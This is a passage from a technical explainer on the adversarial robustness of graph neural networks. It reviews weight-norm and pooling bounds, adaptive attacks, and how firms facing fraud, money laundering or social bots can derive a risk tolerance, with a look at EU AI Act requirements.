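Another problem with the proof is that it applies the argument to each layer separately. A layer's gradient also depends on the other layers, so it may not be zero when that layer has reached its optimum. For example, a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and $w_2$, with the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, has an optimum at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. At $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, the gradient for $w_1$ is −0.25, although $w_1$ is already at its optimum. Treating all the weights as one long vector avoids this problem, since no layer's norm can exceed the norm of the whole vector.

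If the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with curvature of at least $\mu$ everywhere, the influence of the starting weights shrinks with every epoch instead of growing. Ennadir and colleagues also prove a bound for this case, with $(1-\mu/L)^t$ in place of $2^t$. But the loss of a network with several layers isn't convex in its weights.

One can evaluate a finished network without these formulas by measuring the norms of its weights directly. At most, the formulas can suggest starting training with small weights and stopping early.

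The experiments partly support this advice. Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer GCNs on Cora and CiteSeer and measured accuracy after every epoch, with and without attacks that changed 10% to 40% of the edges. Without an attack, accuracy rose and then levelled off, while under attack it rose at first but later fell. The bound grows from the first epoch onwards, which is consistent with the fall but not with the initial rise. In the early epochs, the improvement in the network's predictions outweighs any extra sensitivity to attacks.

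The turning point is a natural place to stop training, but it was found using the test nodes. A practitioner should find it using separate validation nodes, or the accuracy at that point will look better than it is.

In a second experiment, they drew the starting weights from Gaussian distributions with different variances. Larger variances led to a larger drop in accuracy under attack, and the difference between settings was 5 to 15 percentage points when the attack changed 30% or 40% of the edges. They found similar effects for uniform and orthogonal starting weights. On Cora, the choice of starting weights made less difference for RobustGCN and GNN-Jaccard. The largest difference, about 60 points between the best and worst choices, came from a non-graph network classifying handwritten digits.

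### Combining the nodes into one prediction

In graph classification, a pooling step combines the rows of all the nodes into one vector. *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds for feature attacks on a GCN that depend on the pooling method. Let $w_u$ be the walk sum of node $u$, $n$ the number of nodes and $d$ the width of the last layer. The paper again counts walks of length $L-1$, but the bounds below use the correct length $L$. The last column uses the three-node path with layer weights 1.5 and 0.8 and a budget of 0.1.

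| Pooling | Upper bound on the change | Three-node path |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\epsilon\,\Pi\,\sum_u w_u$ | 0.357 |
| Mean | $\epsilon\,\Pi\,\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_u w_u$ | 0.119 |
| Maximum | $\epsilon\,\Pi\,\sqrt{\min(n,d)}\,\max_u w_u$ | 0.135 |

The first two bounds add or average the limits for the individual nodes. The maximum acts on each column separately, so different columns can take their largest entries from different nodes, which is why the factor $\sqrt{\min(n,d)}$ appears.

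The sum has the highest bound, mostly because of its scale. If all the graphs have $n$ nodes, the sum is $n$ times the mean. A linear classifier can divide its weights by $n$ and make the same predictions from the sum as from the mean, so the same attacks succeed on both. The two methods differ in more than scale only when the graphs have different sizes.

Ennadir and colleagues then propose Robust Singular Pooling (RS-Pool). Let $H$ be the table of node outputs, with one row per node. RS-Pool finds the leading singular vector $v_1$, the direction that $H$ stretches most, and outputs $\tau v_1$, where $\tau$ is a scaling factor, not the tolerance of an application. The idea is that the main direction of a large table should barely move when an attacker disturbs a few rows.

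The strength of this effect depends on the gap between the two largest singular values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The published bound is

$$\gamma = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\tau\,\epsilon\,\Pi\,\sum_u w_u^2}{\sigma_1-\sigma_2}.$$

If the gap is small, RS-Pool can be much less stable than the mean. Suppose two nodes have outputs (1, 0) and (0, 0.9), and an attack changes them to (0.94, 0) and (0, 0.96). The leading direction switches from the first axis to the second, and the pooled vector moves by $1.41\,\tau$, while the mean moves by only 0.042.

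The change also cannot exceed $2\tau$, because both pooled vectors have length $\tau$. This cap holds however large the weight norms are, but a smaller $\tau$ also brings the vectors for different classes closer together. In the experiments, Ennadir and colleagues set $\tau$ to the leading singular value divided by a constant. An attacker can change that singular value, so the cap is not fixed in advance, and the theorem does not directly apply because its $\tau$ is a constant.

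An implementation also needs a rule for choosing the sign of the leading singular vector, since $v_1$ and $-v_1$ both qualify. The published algorithm finds one of them by repeated multiplication from a random starting vector. Without a rule, two runs on the same unattacked graph could give outputs $2\tau$ apart.

### Measured effects of pooling

Ennadir and colleagues tested eight pooling methods on eight datasets with attacks that could change 30% of each graph's edges. RS-Pool was the most accurate in 22 of 24 tests, and the two exceptions were random attacks on social network data. Its largest lead was on the protein dataset D&D under PGD, where it scored 30.4% and the next best method scored 16.6%. D&D has two classes, so even 30.4% is worse than guessing. Without an attack, RS-Pool was never the most accurate method, and on the social network dataset REDDIT-B it scored 75.5% while the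 best method scored 80.0%.

These were structural attacks, while the bounds concern features. A fairer test of the bounds comes from the paper's feature attacks on five datasets. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost under PGD:

| Dataset | Sum | Mean | Maximum | RS-Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| D&D | 38.2 | 33.2 | 27.7 | 22.8 |
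| NCI1 | 32.0 | 31.5 | 30.3 | 30.7 |
| ER_MD | 22.1 | 15.8 | 16.1 | 10.8 |
| MSRC_9 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The sum lost the most accuracy on four of the five datasets, as its higher bound suggests, though several of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The bounds do not predict the order of the mean and the maximum. A higher bound also does not always mean lower accuracy under attack, because the sum often starts from a higher accuracy. It was still the most accurate of the three on PROTEINS and NCI1 after the feature attack.

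Under structural PGD attacks, the bounds predicted robustness less well. They imply that the mean is safest, followed by the maximum and then the sum, but accuracy followed this order on only one of the eight datasets, D&D. On PROTEINS, accuracy was 45.8% with the sum, 34.2% with the mean and 28.2% with the maximum.

The paper also measured how far the pooled vectors moved under attack and found the largest distances for the sum, which agrees with the theory. But this would happen even if all the methods were equally easy to fool, since the sum produces larger vectors to begin with.

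### Does a lower bound mean a more robust model?

A lower bound does not necessarily make a network more robust, as rescaling shows. In the three-node path with weights 1.5 and 0.8, the middle node's top class might lead by 0.8. Dividing the last layer's weights by ten lowers the bound on the output from 0.135 to 0.0135, but it also lowers the lead from 0.8 to 0.08. The predictions and successful attacks stay the same, and the margin rule still certifies the middle node's prediction for a budget of 0.419.

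A comparison between two networks should therefore use each network's bound relative to its margin. GCORN's fixed norms prevent rescaling in the graph layers, so its smaller bound is more meaningful than one obtained by shrinking the weights. Even then, the network with the smaller bound may have the higher true risk, because one bound can be looser than the other.

In the noise paper, the GCN had a much lower bound than the GIN but was less accurate in all eight PGD tests. Ennadir and colleagues had concluded from the bounds that the GCN should resist structural attacks better, since normalising by degree weakens the effect of each edge. On Cora, the noisy GCN and the noisy GIN had almost the same accuracy without an attack, 83.2% and 83.0%, but when PGD changed 5% of the edges, the GCN's accuracy fell to 76.6% and the GIN's only to 81.3%. On PubMed with 10% of the edges changed, the GIN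 was more accurate by over 14 points.

Part of the explanation may be that the two networks learned different weights, so the formulas with equal weights don't describe them. But how the attacks were made could matter more. Attackers often design their changes to fool a substitute network, called a surrogate, and then use the altered graph against the real target. Abbahaddou and colleagues did this with a surrogate GCN in a test that combined structural and feature attacks. The noise paper took its attacks from the standard software package DeepRobust and describes none as tailored to a particular defence. If it also used a GCN as the surrogate, the GIN was tested on graphs designed to fool a different kind of network, and its higher accuracy may show only that the attack transferred badly.

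There are other signs that the tests did not reach the worst case. In the combined test on Cora, the plain GCN scored 76.7%, higher than the 73.0% it scored under Mettack alone with the same edge budget. An attacker with more options should be able to do at least as much damage, so the set-ups must have differed or the combined attack must have been weak. Also, Mettack was designed for poisoning, which the bounds do not cover.

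### Attacks adapted to the defence

A transferred attack can greatly understate the risk. Suppose two networks respond linearly to a node's features, with equal strength, but their most sensitive directions are 60° apart. An attack designed for the first network has half its effect on the second, because $\cos 60° = 0.5$. The second network therefore appears twice as robust as the first, although an attack designed for it would do as much damage as the original attack does to the first.

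Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, examined this problem for seven of the most popular defences, including methods that clean the graph, change the architecture or change the training. Almost all earlier evaluations had used attacks that took no account of the defence. When Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, most of the seven showed little or no improvement over an undefended network. They recommend such adaptive attacks as the standard test for any new defence, and provide a collection of altered graphs for a quick first check. A model that fails on these graphs is not robust, but a model that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it.

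This study predates NoisyGNN, GCORN and RS-Pool, so their results still need the same scrutiny. The more recent benchmark by Ngo and colleagues relied on existing attacks, so it does not replace such tests.

An adaptive attack on each method would have to deal with its particular mechanism:

- Against NoisyGNN, the attacker should average the gradient over many draws of the noise, since a single draw may point in a misleading direction.
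- GCORN's projected weights are fixed after training, so the attacker can copy them and follow the gradient of the actual network instead of a plain GCN.
- Against RS-Pool, the attacker can aim to close the gap between the two largest singular values, after which a small change can turn the pooled vector by a right angle.
- A network with small starting weights or fewer epochs requires nothing special, but the attacker must use its final weights and not those of a network trained in the usual way.

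The same approach could test whether lowering the bound helps, by training the same GCN several times with different limits on its weight norms, attacking each version with full knowledge of its weights, and comparing the damage with the ratio of the bound to the margin. If versions with a lower ratio consistently withstood larger attack budgets at a similar accuracy, the bound would be a useful guide for training. None of the four papers reports this experiment. The closest evidence is that GCORN and Parseval regularisation, which both control the norms, improve performance under feature attacks, but those comparisons do not hold the margin fixed.

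## Choosing how much risk to tolerate

When Ennadir and colleagues proposed judging a GNN by an upper bound, they argued that the application determines how low the bound must be. On a social network, a few successful attacks may do little harm, so a fairly high bound could be acceptable. A financial application would need a much lower one. They gave no numbers for either case and no way to calculate them. A practitioner needs such a number, the tolerance $\tau$, and has to derive it from the damage an attack can do.

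### From a loss limit to a tolerance

One way to find $\tau$ and use it has five steps:

1. Name the harmful event. For a payment firm, this could be a fraudulent payment that the model normally flags but lets through because of an attack.
2. Set a realistic budget. List what the attacker can change, such as the destination of their own payments, and how much of it they could change in the period of interest.
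3. Price the harm. Estimate the cost $c$ of each event and decide on the largest total loss $L$ from attacks that the organisation can bear.
4. Derive the tolerance. If the model makes $N$ predictions in that period, the organisation can bear $L/c$ events, so $\tau = L/(cN)$.
5. Compare $\tau$ with the upper bound and with the strongest known attack.

The last step leads to one of these decisions:

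- **Accept** the model if the upper bound is at most $\tau$.
- **Reject** it if a known attack within the budget achieves more than $\tau$.
- Otherwise the result is **undecided**.

As before, the bound and the attack must concern the same event and the same attacker.

An organisation with an undecided result can look for a tighter bound, for example by running an exact verifier on the predictions that lack a certificate. It can also add safeguards. A cap on the number of payments from new accounts reduces the attacker's budget. A delay before large payments leave the bank gives staff time to stop some of them, which reduces the average cost of an evasion.

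### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, certificates show that an attacker can change at most 3% of a model's predictions, and the best known attack changes 0.5%. A social platform that tolerates changes to up to 5% of predictions accepts the model, because even the upper bound is below that limit.

A payment firm has a model with the same two results and uses it to screen 50,000 transactions. Its loss limit is €1 million and each evasion costs €10,000, so it can bear 100 evasions:

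$$\tau = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000 \times 50{,}000} = 0.2\%.$$

The known attack changes 0.5% of the predictions. If these are all evasions, 250 fraudulent payments get through and the firm loses €2.5 million, so it rejects the model. If the best known attack had changed only 0.1%, or 50 predictions, the loss would have been €500,000. The decision would then have remained open, because the upper bound still allows 1,500 evasions and a loss of €15 million.

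| | Social platform | Payment firm | Payment firm, weaker attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Best known attack | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Tolerance | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Decision | Accept | Reject | Undecided |

The firm might resolve the undecided case by counting only the harmful event. The 3% includes legitimate payments that an attacker could get blocked, which is a nuisance but doesn't cost €10,000. Suppose the model flags 400 fraudulent payments and certificates cover 320 of them. At most 80 can then evade detection, which is 0.16% of the 50,000 transactions, and the firm can accept the model. (In practice it would have to estimate this from past payments, since it doesn't know in advance which ones are fraudulent.)

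The loss limit must also leave room for ordinary mistakes. Adversarial risk covers only predictions that change under attack, but the firm loses money on every fraudulent payment it misses. If the limit of €1 million applies to all fraud and the model misses 40 fraudulent payments without any attack, the firm can bear only 60 more misses. Its tolerance falls to 0.12%, so an upper bound of 0.16% is no longer low enough.

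### When attackers choose the largest payments

The calculation so far gives every evasion the same cost, but an attacker who can get 50 payments through will choose valuable ones. If 5% of the payments are worth €105,000 each and the rest €5,000, the average is still €10,000, but 50 large payments would cost the firm €5.25 million instead of €500,000. The firm can bear only nine large evasions, so its tolerance against this attacker is 0.018%.

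The weaker attack may now justify rejecting the model, depending on which predictions it changed. If eight of the 50 evasions were large payments, the loss would be €1.05 million and the firm should reject the model. If only seven were large, the loss would be €950,000 and the result would still be undecided. An attack designed to change as many predictions as possible may not account for the amounts, so the firm should rerun it to maximize the total value of the evasions.

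The upper bound needs the same adjustment. If 80 fraudulent payments have no certificate, the possible loss is their total value, which is €400,000 if they are all small and €8.4 million if they are all large. The firm therefore gains most from certifying its largest payments. Alternatively, staff could check all 2,500 large payments by hand. The 80 uncertified payments that remain would then cost at most €400,000, and the firm could accept the model for the rest.

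### Converting other measures

A limit on how far a network's output moves is not directly comparable with $\tau$, even if the two numbers look similar, because $\tau$ is a share of predictions.

Ennadir and colleagues' bound for noisy networks limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose this bound is 0.002 for a payment model that makes each decision from a single noisy run. Suppose also that the firm will tolerate an increase of at most 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, in the chance that a fraudulent payment gets through. By Pinsker's inequality, the attack could raise that chance by up to $\sqrt{0.002/2}$, or about 3.2 percentage points, which is 16 times the tolerance. To guarantee by this route that the increase stays within the tolerance, the divergence must be at most $2 \times 0.002^2 = 0.000008$.

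The margin rule converts a limit on the scores into a limit on the share of predictions that can change. If no node's row of scores can move by more than 0.135, every prediction with a margin above $\sqrt{2} \times 0.135 = 0.191$ cannot change. If 1,200 of the firm's 50,000 predictions have smaller margins, at most 2.4% can change, and the firm can compare that percentage with $\tau$.

Attack experiments also use various measures. A fall in accuracy on the same nodes gives a lower bound on the share of predictions that changed. A correct prediction has to change to become wrong, so if accuracy falls by 10 points, at least 10% of the predictions changed. The true share may be higher, because some wrong predictions may have become right.

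### Attacks on money-laundering detectors

Money launderers pass criminal proceeds through a series of accounts to hide their origin. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on a GNN that classifies transactions as legal or illegal, using simulated bank data from IBM. The attacker knows the model and the whole transaction graph, but can only redirect illegal transfers, and only to accounts already involved in laundering. The senders, amounts and times stay the same. The budget ranges from 1% to 50% of the illegal transfers.

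This budget is much more realistic than one in the spectral norm. Redirecting a payment changes the adjacency matrix by $\sqrt{2}$ in that norm, so a spectral budget of 1 would rule out even one redirected payment while allowing any number of scattered deletions.

However, the budget leaves out some laundering tactics. Heijmans and colleagues mention that criminals split large transfers into smaller ones and time them to stay below reporting thresholds, but the attacker they consider cannot add transactions or change amounts.

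PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises how well the model ranks illegal transactions above legal ones. The attack reduced it by up to a fifth, but by less than 5% when the attacker redirected no more than 5% of the illegal transfers. Redirecting transfers at random reduced it much less. A bank can't compare these results with its risk tolerance, because PR-AUC covers all possible alarm thresholds and the bank uses only one. It would need to count the illegal transfers that go undetected at that threshold.

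Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked graphs, made the model much more robust. After training against attacks that redirected 20% of the illegal transfers, the model lost no more under a 50% attack than the original model lost when the transfers moved at random. Its PR-AUC without an attack changed by at most 1.3 points. But the paper gives no upper bound, so a bank could use the results to reject a model but not to accept one.

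The bounds for GCNs and GINs do not directly apply here either, because they use a matrix with one entry for each pair of accounts, whereas this model treats every payment as a separate edge. The difference matters because over 91% of the transactions in the data are between pairs of accounts with several payments.

For a bank, monitoring only the number of short loops in the graph would be a weak safeguard against such an attack. Money often moves in these loops, returning to the first account after two or three transfers, and a sudden change in their number would look suspicious. But in a separate test on artificial graphs, Heijmans and colleagues made the attack preserve the loop counts as far as possible, and it lost less than one point of effectiveness.

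### Attacks by fraud gangs

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) considers groups of attackers that add new nodes to hide their existing fraud. It covers fake news, spam reviews and medical insurance claims. The attackers can see the graph and some of the labels but not the detector, so they design the attack on a surrogate network.

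On the insurance data, the damage depended heavily on the detector and on how closely the surrogate resembled it. The table shows the share of the gangs' fraudulent claims that each detector missed. CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA are GNNs designed for fraud detection.

| Detector | No attack | Surrogate is a GCN | Surrogate is the same type as the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 27.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
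| CARE-GNN | 16.4% | 18.6% | 26.8% |
| PC-GNN | 16.2% | 19.8% | 20.6% |
| GAGA | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.0% |

Only 1,264 of the 122,792 claims in the data are fraudulent, so the increases in the last column have to be converted to shares of all claims before they can be compared with a tolerance for all claims. If the increases applied to all the fraudulent claims, the GCN would miss about 907 more, or 0.74% of all claims, GAGA 245 more (0.20%) and CARE-GNN 131 more (0.11%). An insurer with the payment firm's tolerance of 0.2% would reject the GCN, while GAGA would be just inside the limit and CARE-GNN would be undecided. This assumes that all the gangs could attack at once with the same success, whereas the experiments attacked for one gang at a time.

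The specialised detectors did worse on fake news. With a GCN as the surrogate, the share of fake news that CARE-GNN missed rose from 48.0% to 88.4%. On spam reviews, PC-GNN's miss rate rose from 59.1% to 94.2%, but GAGA's rose only from 28.0% to 29.6%. The number of nodes a gang could add depended on the size of its neighbourhood, and the fake-news graph has about 234 edges per node, compared with seven in the insurance graph, so these differences do not show that social data are inherently easier to attack.

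Larger gangs were also more successful. The share of fake news that CARE-GNN missed rose from 48.0% to 58.7% when a gang and its neighbours totalled at most ten nodes, and from 55.0% to 98.7% when they totalled more than 1,000. Anyone who bases a tolerance on attacks by individuals could therefore greatly underestimate the risk from organised fraud.

Most upper bounds assume a fixed number of nodes, so they do not cover attackers who add nodes by opening new accounts. One remedy for a GCN is to include spare nodes without edges in the graph from the start. These don't affect the other nodes until the attacker links them, and the attack then consists of new edges and changed features. The budget must allow large feature changes at the spare nodes, because the attacker can fill in a new account's profile freely.

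Existing accounts also have details that cost nothing to change, such as username length. Changing that alone could alter 29.1% of the Amazon predictions that Liu and colleagues tested.

### Attacks on social bot detectors

Social bots are automated accounts that pose as people. *My Brother Helps Me* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that hides a bot by creating one new account and linking it to the network. The attacker doesn't know the detector, so they design the new account using a surrogate model, then translate the result into a profile that someone could actually create. The attack succeeded for over 73% of target bots on two Twitter datasets, and the detectors recognised fewer than 13% of the new accounts as bots.

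The 73% success rate is for separate attacks, each with its own new account. Hiding 1,000 bots this way would take about 1,000 new accounts, so the attacker's realistic budget depends on how hard accounts are to open. A platform can make the attack harder without changing the model by requiring a phone number for every account.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RoBCtrl*, instead considered one attacker who tries to reduce a detector's accuracy across the whole network. The attacker adds 50 artificial accounts that resemble slightly altered copies of existing ones, and uses reinforcement learning to choose links between accounts. Yang and colleagues tested six GNNs on four datasets:

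| Dataset | Smallest fall in accuracy (points) | Largest fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 1.4 | 31.5 |
| MGTAB-Large | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| Cresci-15 | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| MGTAB | 0.2 | 6.6 |

In 17 of the 24 tests, accuracy fell by more than five points. If the tests covered the same accounts before and after the attack, even the invented social platform with its 5% tolerance would have to reject the detector in those cases. However, the attacker had a large budget of one to three added links for every labelled account, or about 9,100 links on TwiBot-20.

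The small losses on MGTAB are less reassuring than they look. About 73% of its labelled accounts are human, so a detector that calls every account human would be about 73% accurate. Two of the six detectors were only about that accurate before the attack, at 73.0% and 72.4%, so they had little or no advantage over this baseline to lose.

MGTAB-Large has the same proportion of humans, and five of the six detectors had an accuracy between 70.8% and 72.2% on it after the attack. They may have been missing nearly all the bots, even though their accuracy had fallen by only 10 to 12 points. A platform should therefore define the harmful event as a missed bot and measure that directly.

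### Severe social harms and recoverable financial losses

The contrast between social networks and finance depends on the assumption that a successful attack on a social network matters little. This is reasonable for a bot that promotes a brand of shoes, but Wang and colleagues also list extreme propaganda, political conspiracy theories and election interference among the uses of social bots, and the harm these do is hard to quantify.

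The harm from hidden bots may also grow out of proportion to their number, whereas the formula for $\tau$ assumes that each account adds the same amount. A single bot may have almost no influence, while 1,000 coordinated bots could make a false story look popular. If a platform with 10 million accounts decides that it cannot accept 1,000 hidden bots during an election, its tolerance must be below 0.01%, which is one twentieth of the payment firm's 0.2%. At a tolerance of 5%, it would accept up to 500,000 changed predictions.

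Financial losses, on the other hand, are sometimes small or recoverable. If the payment firm could recover an average of 95% of the money from each evasion, the cost per evasion would fall from €10,000 to €500. The firm could then bear 2,000 evasions and its tolerance would be 4%, so it could accept the model, whose upper bound is 3%. It should be careful with such an average, though, because attackers will prefer payments that are hard to reverse.

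How much risk to tolerate also depends on whose losses count. When a laundered transfer gets through, a bank may lose no money beyond possible fines, but the transfer may help fund further crime. Similarly, election interference may do great harm to the public but little to the platform it happens on. In both cases, a tolerance based only on the operator's losses would be too high.

The sector alone is a poor guide to how much risk to tolerate. A detector for routine spam can probably tolerate more risk than one for fraud in irreversible payments, but a bot detector used during an election may need a smaller upper bound on risk than a fraud detector whose alerts concern small, refundable purchases.

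### What regulators require

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Providers also need measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The article does not set a maximum adversarial risk, an attack budget or a minimum share of certified predictions.

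The second paragraph of Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page, requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues found shortcomings in the article's provisions and discussed how recent machine-learning research could inform the standards.

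Annex III of the Act's 2024 text classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A bank that uses a GNN for credit scoring would therefore have to comply with Article 15, while the payment firm in the example normally would not. Ennadir and colleagues' contrast might lead one to expect nearly the opposite, since people actively try to evade fraud detectors.

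The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 15 stays the same, because the amendments in the official text on EUR-Lex skip from Article 11 to Article 17. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased with the delay.

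Technical standards could eventually be more specific. If a provider follows the EU's harmonised standards, its system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development.

Banks also have to follow guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from wrong or misused models. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that asked banks to validate their models, have independent experts challenge them, and keep model risk within the board's tolerance. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published similar principles in 2023, under which each bank's board sets its appetite for model risk. Neither document gives a numerical limit for adversarial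 risk, so a bank using the rule above has to choose its own loss limit and attack budget.
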